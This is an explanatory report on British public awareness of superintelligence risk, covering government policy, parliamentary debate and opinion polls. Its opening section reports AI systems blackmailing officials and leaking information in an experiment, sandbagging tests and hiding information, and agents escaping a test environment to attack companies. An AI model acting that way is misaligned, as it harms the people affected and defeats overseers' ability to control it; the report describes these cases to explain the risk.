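# Public awareness of superintelligence risk in the United Kingdom, and how campaigners try to raise it among policymakers

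## Superintelligence, its feared dangers and who decides about AI in Britain

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work. It remains hypothetical, but some leading AI companies say they intend to build it. Some researchers, company heads and politicians have warned that people might be unable to control it and that, at worst, it could kill everyone. In Britain, the warning has reached Parliament, and it reached the prime minister in late 2026.

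### The terms and the argument

Definitions of superintelligence differ, which matters when pollsters ask about it or MPs try to legislate on it. The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers before debates, describes an AI that could outcompete humans in all cognitive tasks. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a LabourList article in favour of a ban, sets a lower threshold of "most cognitive and economically valuable tasks". Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in September 2026 that defines it without comparing it to humans. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026), the bill covers any AI system able to do serious damage to national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. A system might meet that definition despite being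 worse than people at most things, while one that was superb at mathematics might not.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. The House of Lords Library distinguishes a passive form from an active one, following the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which the 30 countries at Britain's 2023 AI summit commissioned. In passive loss of control, people stop supervising the system. They may do so because its decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow, because they trust it too much, or because their company fears losing to rivals that automate faster. In active loss of control, the system undermines its overseers. Somebody could design it to do that, or it could happen by accident through misalignment, which is behaviour that conflicts with what humans intended. For example, if developers specify a goal slightly wrongly, the system may hide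 information or underperform on a test because this helps it pursue the goal as specified. The Library cites an experiment in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave AI models harmless business goals in a fictional company, and some models blackmailed officials and leaked sensitive information.

Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. The argument for it is roughly that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, but nobody yet has a reliable way to give such systems the intended goals or to check that they have them. A system with the wrong goals and superior abilities could prevent its overseers from correcting it, and if it had also gained control of something such as weapons or financial systems, the harm might have no upper limit. Some people add that AI could build more capable AI with no human involved, which is called recursive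 self-improvement, and that its abilities could then grow faster than the methods for checking them.

Each step is open to dispute. When the Library wrote its briefing in December 2025, experts agreed that existing systems could not undermine human control, although some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities required. They disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk. This was before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked real companies in the summer of 2026. The last step, from an uncontrolled system to human extinction, depends on the system's powers and objectives, which nobody can observe in advance.

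Some of the people who accept the argument work for AI companies. OpenAI has written that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and that nobody should deploy them without being able to control them. In a post quoted in a second briefing on Mondaq, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The best-known parliamentarians who accept the argument include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Lord Goldsmith, a former environment minister. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported in December 2025 that the two led a call by more than 100 parliamentarians for tighter regulation. ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group that briefs lawmakers on extinction risk and seeks to prohibit superintelligence, organised that call and later drafted Sobel's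 bill.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took the opposite view in February 2024, judging apocalyptic concerns exaggerated. It said that the government had become too focused on a narrow idea of AI safety, at the expense of opportunities and of nearer security and social risks, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Much of this argument is about priorities, and a person could accept it while still thinking the remote danger real. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and other experts had argued more directly against fears of existential risk in the *Economist* in 2023, under a headline that described such fears as overdone. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, took a position somewhere in between in October 2025. He said that he was not forecasting "Hollywood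 movie scenarios", but that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm.

### What it means to be aware of the danger

"Awareness" of the danger covers at least five states of mind: having heard of it, being able to say roughly why a capable system might slip out of human control, believing in the danger, worrying about it, and giving it priority over other concerns, which pollsters call salience. None of these guarantees the next. A person can believe that AI might end humanity because a famous scientist said so, without being able to give a reason, while someone who follows the whole argument may think the chance small and worry anyway. Many people who worry will still vote on hospital waiting times. Wanting the government to act is separate again, since people often support safety rules for things they hardly ever think about.

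LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, told MPs on 30 November that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet. He had therefore heard the case that AI mattered that much, and it had not convinced him at first. He then praised the minister, Kanishka Narayan, for raising everyone's understanding far above its level of a few months earlier, which suggests that understanding had been thin too. The *Financial Times*, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, called AI a "largely peripheral" issue for him in July. An AI minister also deals with growth and public services, so his reluctance is evidence about his view of AI in general more than of superintelligence. By late November he was warning that AI could escape control, but whether he already believed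 this when he took office is unknown.

### Who can act

Until July 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the previous Conservative government had created in 2023, was responsible for AI. Burnham abolished it on his first day. The Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, took over responsibility for AI strategy, AI in public services and the AI Security Institute, and gained a new AI Taskforce and a prime-ministerial adviser on AI, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). AI regulation went to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. The post of technology secretary no longer exists. Narayan works across both departments and attends Cabinet.

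Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the change "a big mistake" that would waste time, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Downing Street argued that spreading DSIT's work across departments would embed technology in economic policy. The reorganisation both helps and hinders anyone trying to warn the top of government. AI is now handled close to the prime minister, but the people who assess the danger and the people who would write the rules answer to different departments.

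The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Ministers launched it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its staff look for dangerous behaviour in models, design methods to stop AI systems from undermining their overseers, and fund research on alignment. AISI has no statutory powers, so developers choose whether to let it test a model, and it cannot block a release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers that Sobel chairs, criticised this arrangement in September 2026, as ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reported. Anthropic, for example, decided not to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, according to the Mondaq briefing that quotes Hubinger. AISI does have expertise and money. Its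 annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million that its American counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

Only Parliament can turn any of this into law. In the House of Commons the government normally has a majority and controls most of the timetable, so a bill that ministers oppose rarely gets far. MPs outside government can still bring private member's bills, question ministers and sit on select committees, which take evidence and publish recommendations that the government need not follow. The House of Lords revises bills, and peers have used that role to propose emergency shutdown powers over AI. The Lords can also delay most bills, but the Commons can usually overrule them. The Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd and the Northern Ireland Assembly run health and education in their nations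 and can decide how AI is used in those services. They can also debate the wider danger, but a ban on superintelligence would rest largely on national security and treaties, which remain with Westminster.

### The bill that did not come

Britain took up the subject early. On 1 and 2 November 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the countries present signed a declaration acknowledging substantial risks from misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same government had chosen not to legislate. Its 2023 white paper gave existing regulators non-statutory principles to apply in their own fields and left the technology itself unregulated.

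In its 2024 manifesto, Labour made a firmer promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". When the new government set out its programme in the King's Speech that July, it committed only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Ministers planned a narrow bill requiring companies to submit their models to AISI for testing, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian report from June 2025. The bill would have given AISI the access it still lacks.

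No draft bill appeared. In January 2025 the government said it would make AISI a statutory body and consult on legislation, and in March a minister repeated that a consultation would come "in due course". By June the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted a comprehensive bill that also covered copyright in the next session of Parliament. His successor, Liz Kendall, told a Commons committee in December 2025 that she was considering specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill". Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, an opinion article from spring 2026, put the time without a bill or consultation at about 20 months. The next session opened in May 2026, and by September there was still no AI bill.

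Explanations for the retreat differ. The LabourList article attributes it to competing priorities. Mediafax reported that ministers wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a peer said that Britain feared impeding growth and argued that regulation had damaged innovation in Europe. Hansen, writing from the left in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, attributes the retreat to the influence of American technology companies, though more as political argument than as documented history. DSIT said that regulators already covered AI and could keep pace with it. That defence is reasonable for a medical device or a credit-scoring tool, but weaker for a model still in training, which no sector regulator oversees.

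### The government's position in December 2026

Burnham set out his policy on 30 November 2026 before the Liaison Committee of select committee chairs. He read from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which AISI's two directors had sent him the day before. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. In the passages made public with his evidence, the directors warned of lost control and significant harm but did not predict extinction.

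The principle Burnham drew from this was that humans must always retain control over AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails that he wants other countries to accept:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
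- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham hopes its leaders will agree to these principles as a "Manchester Compact" at their summit that November. He conceded that the world could not wait that long to act. The G20 works by consensus, and President Trump has dismissed international guardrails.

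At home, Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he would chair, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services and data centres. The bill would make Britain harder to attack, but it does not regulate how companies develop frontier models. The government asks those companies for transparency and offers AISI's help in return. It has rejected the emergency shutdown power, or "kill switch", that peers proposed. The Cabinet Office said that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", because blocking access at home would not stop others from developing or misusing the systems elsewhere.

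That objection has some force, since American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, but the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks it insufficient. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal right to examine a model and of any power to halt its deployment. The MPs asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a regulator separate from AISI that could pause dangerous training, and they insisted that the search for an international agreement must not delay protection at home, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The next King's Speech is unlikely before late 2027, though ministers can introduce a bill sooner. Burnham's announcement included no such bill.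 On 3 December Narayan said in India that the two countries would work on technical standards to keep AI under human control, as Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards* reported.

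## How many Britons think AI could end humanity

Surveys since late 2025 have put the share of Britons who see AI as a possible threat to humanity at anywhere from about one in five to three in four. In December 2025, YouGov reported that 75% of UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. In September 2026, Public First polled six countries for Politico, and nearly two-thirds of British respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "destroy humanity". Censuswide surveyed British adults that autumn, and only 19% called AI a "threat to humanity", according to TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI*. The last two surveys were close together, so a change of opinion is unlikely to explain the difference. Most of the gap comes from what the pollsters asked and how they let people answer.

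### The three surveys

All three pollsters used prompted questions, which name the danger and ask people to react to it. They had little else in common.

| | YouGov | Public First | Censuswide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | None named | Politico | None named |
| Dates | 4 and 8 December 2025 | 13–15 September 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Sample | 1,287 and 1,187 UK adults | Over 2,000 UK adults | 2,000 British adults |
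| Subject | Concern that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | AI as a "threat to humanity" |
| Answers on offer | Very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned | From "almost certainly" through significant and moderate risk down to none | Apparently one worry among several |
| Result | 75% concerned, 20% not | Nearly two-thirds moderate or higher | 19% |

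YouGov's 75% combines the 29% who were very concerned and the 45% who were somewhat concerned, and the one-point difference is due to rounding. The company ran two surveys four days apart, one with general questions about AI and one about AI that takes actions. The question on humanity appears to come from the first. YouGov's article summarises the question but doesn't give its full wording.

Nearly two-thirds of Britons in Public First's poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), a Greek version of Politico's article, which puts France, Canada and the United States at the same level. Politico's headline figure combines the top three answers, which The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), an American report on the poll, gives as AI almost certainly destroying humanity,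 a significant risk of it and a moderate risk. The combined figure ran from 55% to 65% across the six countries. It was 62.3% in France, according to the French technology site Clubic, so the British figure is very likely in the low or middle sixties. An average of 12% across the six countries chose "almost certainly", and between 22% and 33% in each country thought the risk very low or non-existent, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report.

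Censuswide's survey was mainly about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Censuswide asked people how much control they would give an agent (84% would allow a moderate amount at most) and who should be responsible if one went wrong. TechRadar doesn't report the wording of the question about worries or who paid for the survey, and the only expert it quotes, a partner at the law firm Punter Southall, discusses liability. The 19% therefore looks like a by-product of research on another subject and deserves less weight than the other two figures.

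### How the question shapes the answer

Part of the gap probably arises because some polls ask about the danger in a separate question, while others include it in a list of worries about AI. People asked how concerned they are about a threat to humanity have to consider it, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer. People given a list also have to consider worries such as fraud, jobs and privacy, and will tend to pick whatever feels most immediate.

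Censuswide's respondents seem to have chosen their worries from such a list. The threat to humanity was chosen by 19%, and 14% worried that AI would get them into legal trouble. If people could choose several worries, 19% is the share who worried about this one at all. If they could choose only one, it is the share who put the end of humanity above every other problem with AI, which would be a large share. Either way, the other 81% did not deny the danger by leaving it out. Only 9% said they had no worries about AI, so TechRadar reads too much into the 19% when it cites the figure to support its view that Britons are not scared of AI.

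The word "concerned" adds to the difference. Concern depends on how bad an event would be as well as how probable it is, so people can reasonably be concerned about a catastrophe they consider unlikely. A question about likelihood leaves out much of this concern. American polls give some idea of the effect. Jain reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June 2026 thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In September, 63% of Public First's American respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Part of the gap may reflect a real change in opinion, since Public First did its interviews while warnings from Anthropic's staff were in the news. The polls also covered different groups, as registered voters are not the same as all adults. Still, a rise that large in under four months would be extraordinary,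 and "moderate risk" is much easier to accept than "likely".

The surveys also describe the harm differently. A "threat to humanity" could mean extinction, mass unemployment, a war fought by machines or people forgetting how to think for themselves. "Destroy humanity" is narrower, although some respondents may have taken it to mean the collapse of civilisation rather than the death of everyone. YouGov's "eventually" sets no time limit, so a person who expects trouble in 500 years can agree. None of the three surveys asked directly whether AI would cause the death of all humans by a given date.

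Then there is the matter of how many levels a scale has and where the pollster draws the line for the headline. The French results from Public First, which Clubic gives answer by answer, make this easy to follow:

- 12.2% thought the destruction of humanity by AI almost certain.
- Another 23.5% saw a significant risk, which makes 35.7% so far.
- Another 26.6% saw a moderate risk, which makes 62.3%.
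- Only 6.3% saw no danger at all.

Depending on the cut-off, the same survey answers can show that 12%, 36% or 62% of French adults think AI may destroy humanity. That 50-point range is nearly as large as the gap between Censuswide's figure and YouGov's. Similarly, YouGov's 75% falls to 29% if only the "very concerned" are counted. The British figures for each level may differ somewhat from the French ones, but the choice of cut-off affects the result in the same way.

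More than two-fifths of the people counted in the French headline figure chose "moderate". Respondents without a firm view often choose a middle option, and nobody knows what probability they had in mind. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whose estimate is more than 10%, might have chosen "moderate" or "significant", and so might someone who put the chance at one in a thousand and considered even that too high.

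"Don't know" answers also matter, though much less for YouGov's question than for some others. YouGov's concerned and unconcerned respondents add up to 95%, and dropping the remaining 5% would raise the concerned share only from 75% to 79%. The effect is larger in an April 2026 study by King's College London, in which 24% of 2,000 UK respondents aged 16 and over agreed that AI was positive for humanity, 39% disagreed and 37% did neither. Excluding that last group would have changed the result to 38% agreeing and 62% disagreeing, making the public seem more decided than it was. A list question hides this group altogether, because people who have never thought about the danger leave the box empty, as do people who have studied the argument and rejected it.

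Finally, earlier questions can affect answers to later ones. YouGov also asked people which tasks they would never trust AI with, and 66% named political decisions and 63% the handling of sensitive personal data. People who have just answered that question may be warier when asked whether AI could end humanity. The order of the answers can also matter, since some people favour the first or last option. Pollsters can deal with this by varying the order. AP-NORC (2025), an American polling partnership, reversed the answers for half of its sample when it asked whether the country was heading in the right direction. Without the full questionnaires, nobody can tell how much order affected any of the three British figures. It is unlikely to have shifted them by tens of percentage points, but it could easily have shifted them by a few.

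### Why chance cannot explain the gap

Every poll also has some random error, because a different sample of people would have given slightly different results. Suppose that exactly half of all adults hold a view and a pollster picks 2,000 of them at random. The standard error, which measures how far such samples typically differ from the true figure, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. Around 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure, so the margin of error is about 2.2 points either way, the same margin that Public First states for its poll.

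The margin of error is widest when answers split evenly. The same formula gives 1.7 points for Censuswide's 19% and 2.4 points for YouGov's 75%, which is based on 1,287 people. The margin for the difference between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, or about 2.9 points here. The two results differ by 56 points, which random sampling error cannot explain. It cannot plausibly explain the gap of about 12 points between YouGov and Public First either, since their combined margin is just over 3 points.

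Real margins are usually somewhat wider than this formula suggests. AP-NORC stated a margin of 3.8 points for a sample of 1,183, while the formula gives about 2.8. The difference comes from complications such as weighting, which counts some people's answers more than others', so the result depends on fewer people. AP-NORC's sample was as precise as a simple random sample of about 665 people. If the British polls lost precision at the same rate, a sample of 2,000 would have a margin of about 2.9 points, still far smaller than 56.

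The formula does not account for question wording or for people who had no chance of taking part. A margin of 2.2 points means that asking a similar sample the same question would probably give a similar number, but that number could still differ by more than 2.2 points from what Britons believe about extinction.

### Who answers online polls

Most commercial online polls use panels of people who have signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. The pollster invites some members and then weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population. For example, if women aged 18 to 24 made up 5% of adults but only 4% of a sample, the pollster would count each of their answers 1.25 times.

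The companies weight by different characteristics. YouGov used age, gender, education, region and social grade. *New Polling for POLITICO* (Walkden, 2026) reports that Public First weighted 2,007 online responses to an earlier British survey, in August, by region, social grade and "interlocking" age and gender. Interlocking means that the pollster matches combinations such as older men or younger women, instead of matching the totals for age and gender separately. The listed characteristics do not include education, which could matter if graduates and non-graduates hold different views of AI.

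Weighting corrects for the characteristics on the list and anything closely tied to them, but not for differences between people who join panels and otherwise similar people who do not. This matters in polls about AI because people who take online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than average, and people who are rarely or never online are missing altogether. It is unclear whether this makes the published figures too high or too low. People who avoid computers may fear AI more because it is unfamiliar, or less because they hear fewer of the warnings.

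Other methods reduce the problem. Verian (2026), which polled the UK public about AI in January, recruits its panel by random selection, so people cannot volunteer. It weights the results for each person's chance of selection, and then for differences in who responded. Verian concedes that a quick web-only poll is more limited than a full social survey, which would take two to three weeks and include telephone interviews, but it says the make-up of the sample suffers only modestly. The annual engagement survey that DSIT ran before its abolition steered people towards an online form but also offered a paper version. Using Public First's exact question in a survey of that kind would show how much the choice of panel matters. Results were similar in four countries with different panels, which is mildly reassuring, but one company ran all of the polls, so any flaw in its method would affect them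 all.

A single poll shows roughly how many people chose a given answer to a particular wording on particular days. For Britain, that is enough to show that more than a fringe takes the danger seriously, since just 20% told YouGov that they were not very or not at all concerned. It is not enough to show that most people expect the worst, because YouGov did not ask about likelihood and Public First's majority depends on including those who chose "moderate". Nor can a poll show whether respondents had thought about the matter before being asked. The answers are evidence about public opinion, not about how probable extinction is.

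A single poll also can't show change over time, and comparing polls from different pollsters can be very misleading. In September 2026, YouGov published an article titled *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, but comparing YouGov's 75% from December 2025 with Public First's figure of nearly two-thirds from September 2026 could suggest that worry had fallen.

### Differences between groups

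Belief that AI could end humanity probably varies between groups, but the published British figures mostly cover related attitudes, such as whether AI is good for humanity or whether people trust it. French and American surveys offer more detail on extinction itself. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a 2025 review of mostly British and American surveys, notes that attitudes to AI can vary a good deal between cultures, so those results may not apply to Britain. Small groups also have large margins of error. A British sample of 2,000 contains perhaps 200 people aged 18 to 24, which gives a margin of about 7 points before allowing for weighting.

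Men tend to view AI more favourably than women do. In the King's College London study, 30% of men and 18% of women said that AI was positive for humanity (Simperl, 2026, *More fear than hope*). Among university students, who were more positive overall, about six in ten men and four in ten women said the same. Women are probably also more inclined to believe that AI poses an existential danger, but disliking a technology is different from expecting it to kill everyone, and women could be thinking mainly of jobs or fake sexual images.

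Trust in AI varies a great deal with age. In YouGov's survey, 33% of Britons aged 18 to 24 said their trust in AI had grown over the past year, against 11% of those aged 55 and over. Censuswide found that 47% of over-55s would refuse to give an AI agent any control over their lives, compared with 34% of all adults. But when YouGov asked about AI that makes decisions or takes actions, 56% of 18-to-24-year-olds expressed distrust and only 20% any trust, fairly close to the figures for the whole population (60% and 14%).

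Public First's American results give the most detail on party differences because it sorted respondents by their vote in the 2024 presidential election. According to The Blaze, 17% on each side thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a significant or moderate risk, the total was 72% on the left and 61% on the right. Most of that gap came from those who saw a significant risk (26% on the left, 17% on the right). In Europe and Canada, unease about the pace of AI development largely crosses party lines, according to Politico's article, as cited in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026). If the same is true of belief in extinction, British campaigners have no obvious partisan supporters or opponents.

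The role of AI use is the most disputed. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American organisation, sees Public First's results as a classic technology panic. He argues that people fear AI before they have much experience of it, and that the experience will come, according to Clubic. His argument has some merit, because people who know a technology only from headlines may well overestimate what it can do. In every country polled except Spain, at least a third of adults rarely or never use AI, and 37% of Britons told YouGov that they had not used it at all in the past year.

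So far, though, there is little sign that familiarity with AI reduces fear of it. Among French 18-to-24-year-olds, only 4.8% never use AI, yet this age group was the most likely to want its development paused. In Britain, 58% of people that age use AI frequently, compared with 19% of those aged 55 and over, yet most of the younger group still distrust it to act by itself. Neither comparison is conclusive, because young and old people differ in many ways besides their use of AI, and people can want a pause or distrust an AI agent without expecting extinction. A fair test of Chilson's argument would ask the extinction question of frequent users and non-users of the same age, sex and education, then ask the same people again a year later.

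## What the public knows and how high it ranks the danger

Only 3% of respondents in Ipsos' *Issues Index August 2026* (2026) mentioned AI when asked to name the important issues facing Britain. A month later, nearly two-thirds of Public First's British respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Both results can be true because people can accept that a danger exists when somebody names it but otherwise give it little thought. Many also know little about what AI companies are trying to build.

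### What people know about superintelligence

Public First polled UK adults before the July 2024 general election for *What does the public think about AI? UK, 2024*. In that poll, 40% said they had been unaware that leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence, which the pollster described as an AI significantly more intelligent than any human. The other 60% had not necessarily known, since some may have been unsure and people often claim to have heard of things they haven't.

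About half of people (51%) thought trying to build superintelligence was a bad idea, and 21% thought it was a good idea. A larger share, 60%, called it dangerous, so at least some of those who saw a danger did not call the attempt a bad idea.

When asked what would follow if somebody succeeded within 30 years, 70% of respondents thought it likely that people would use the system to create new weapons, and 38% thought it likely that the system would actively seek to destroy human civilisation. Respondents could have based either answer on films without knowing the argument about loss of control, which doesn't depend on a system having the goal of destroying anyone.

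Understanding of the technology was also limited. Only 31% felt confident they could explain how modern AI models worked, and half thought an AI would need to feel emotions to be as smart as a human. Many respondents believed AI was good at maths and bad at sounding sympathetic, which according to Public First was almost the opposite of the truth at the time. A fifth thought AI as clever as a human already existed.

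The share who don't know what the companies are aiming for has probably fallen since then, because politicians and company heads now talk about superintelligence in public, but only repeating the question would show by how much. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the survey of April 2026, gives more recent evidence of what the public knows, but it concerns jobs. The median guess was that 35% of UK workers had jobs with tasks that AI could perform or enhance. The International Monetary Fund's estimate is 70%, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026).

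People did better on something they could see around them, with nearly half (48%) knowing that the number of advertised entry-level jobs had fallen since 2022. University students, who use AI far more than most people, were more than twice as likely as the general public to believe wrongly that it had risen (19% against 9%). Heavy use of AI evidently doesn't teach people much about its effects on society.

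It is also unclear whether people who know more about AI worry more about it. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, which commissioned YouGov to survey UK adults in December 2025, think such people often do. In their report, *What the UK public thinks about AI*, 63% of university-educated people were concerned about the future of AI, compared with 72% of non-graduates. This is slight evidence against their view, though a degree is a poor measure of what somebody knows about AI. Both organisations support regulation and use the survey to advise on political messages, so their interpretation is less trustworthy than their figures.

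### What comes to mind without a prompt

The best British evidence on whether people think of AI unprompted is also from 2024. Between 31 July and 2 August, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, asked an online sample of British adults to list, in three blank spaces, the things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". It kept 1,452 responses after removing those of poor quality.

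OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini sorted each answer into one of about 20 categories and then checked its own sorting. Researchers reviewed and corrected the results by hand. The AI category included any reference to AI or robots, but vague mentions of technology went into a different category. Rethink Priorities weighted the sample by age, gender, ethnicity, region, education and vote in the 2024 election.

It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, about the same as natural disasters such as earthquakes and storms (10%). Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42% and pandemics with 37%. A quarter named asteroids, solar flares or other cosmic events. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, had asked similar questions abroad and found similar results, with about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people naming AI.

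The 9% is the share of Britons who named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. It could include people who thought extinction unlikely, and it leaves out anyone who ranked AI fourth, so it doesn't measure how many believed AI would end humanity. The limit of three may also explain why Reform UK voters tended to name AI more often than other voters did. Fewer of them named climate change, which left space for another answer.

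Two other surveys asked about the same dangers in different ways. In 2023, YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes of extinction and let them choose up to three. In 2024, Public First asked how likely each danger was to cause extinction within 100 years and counted the people who put the chance above 10%.

| | Rethink Priorities, 2024 | YouGov, 2023 | Public First, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Name three causes | Pick up to three from a list | Rate each danger separately |
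| Climate change | 58% | 38% | About 34% |
| Asteroids | 25%, with other cosmic events | 20% | About 14% |
| AI | 9% | 17% | 24% |

The percentages are hard to compare because most people in Rethink Priorities' survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two each, which lowers YouGov's figures for every danger. The ranking of the dangers is more informative. When people had to think of causes themselves, nearly three times as many named cosmic events as named AI, but when Public First asked about each danger separately, more people saw a serious chance of extinction from superintelligence than from an asteroid. AI was also the danger that more people chose from YouGov's list than named unprompted, even though the format lowered the figures for climate change and asteroids.

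Rethink Priorities offers two possible explanations for the gap. People may never have thought of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible once somebody suggests it, or they may have thought of it and left it out for fear of looking silly. The first seems likelier to explain most of the gap, since people were typing their answers into an online form and a quarter of them mentioned things like asteroids. Embarrassment probably matters less now that a prime minister talks about AI escaping control, so if it explained most of the gap in 2024, the unprompted figure should have risen a good deal since.

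### Extinction and the nearer worries

People who do think about AI mostly worry about harms that could affect them personally. In the survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, 51% of UK adults were "extremely" concerned about deepfakes, meaning fake images, video or audio made with AI, and another 26% were "very" concerned. This was the most intense of the 14 worries the survey tested. Fake images that damage somebody's reputation had also been the greatest worry in Public First's survey 18 months earlier, although people were more familiar with the risk of unemployment. Public First also found concern about criminals using AI to con people out of money.

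Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights asked people how likely they thought each harm was and how much it concerned them. Loss of privacy and the replacement of low-paid workers scored high on both. People were also very concerned about AI helping to make biological weapons or gaining control of nuclear ones, but they considered these harms less likely. A third or more were "extremely" concerned about the nuclear risk, a high figure for something many of them don't expect. Extinction probably belongs in the same group, because it frightens people but few of them plan for it.

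The two organisations also held five focus groups, and participants in each one raised, unprompted, the question of who would gain from AI. "Not us. Just the billionaires," said one. In the survey, 68% thought that AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. This complaint about the people who own AI is different from a fear that nobody will be able to control it.

Of the public's nearer-term worries about AI, job losses have the most detailed British figures. In an April 2026 survey by King's College London, 69% of the public were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI, and 57% expected AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment. The survey also found that 22% thought AI would destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, 31% expected job losses too slow to cause unrest, 16% believed new jobs would appear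 fast enough for society to adapt without major disruption, and 31% didn't know.

Among people in work, 69% were worried about what AI job losses would do to the economy, but only 38% were worried about losing their own job to AI, including 16% who were very worried. If most workers think that job losses, the best-known danger of AI, will mainly affect other people, the risk from superintelligence is even less likely to feel urgent, because it has no date and no precedent.

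### AI in the issue trackers

An issue tracker asks the same question about national problems at regular intervals. Ipsos asks people what they see as the most important issue facing Britain and then what other important issues there are, without showing them a list. It interviewed 995 British adults between 5 and 11 August 2026, who named just under three issues each on average:

- Immigration: 42%
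- The economy: 32%
- Inflation and prices: 21%
- The NHS: 20%
- Housing: 13%
- Pollution, the environment and climate change: 13%
- Unemployment: 11%
- AI or technology: 3%

Five of the 995 respondents called AI or technology the most important issue, against 230 for immigration. These figures overstate concern about superintelligence, because Ipsos counts AI together with other technology, and some who named it will have been thinking of jobs or deepfakes. The share naming it was highest, at 5%, among people in managerial and professional households. Only 26 people named it at all, too few to support finer comparisons.

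Other catastrophes were named no more often than AI. Only 1% named nuclear weapons or nuclear war, and nobody named a pandemic, although these had been the second and third most common answers when Rethink Priorities asked what might end humanity. So the low figure for AI is not good evidence that people find the warnings about it especially hard to believe. When asked about important issues, people seem to name problems they are already living with. Climate change is named more often than the other global dangers, perhaps because it also affects energy bills, floods and everyday party politics.

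The Office for National Statistics gives people a list and lets them choose as many issues as they like, which produces much higher percentages. In its October 2026 survey of 3,520 adults, 90% chose the cost of living, 79% the NHS and 71% the economy (ONS, 2026). Those have been the top three since the question began in October 2022. AI is not among the issues the bulletin highlights.

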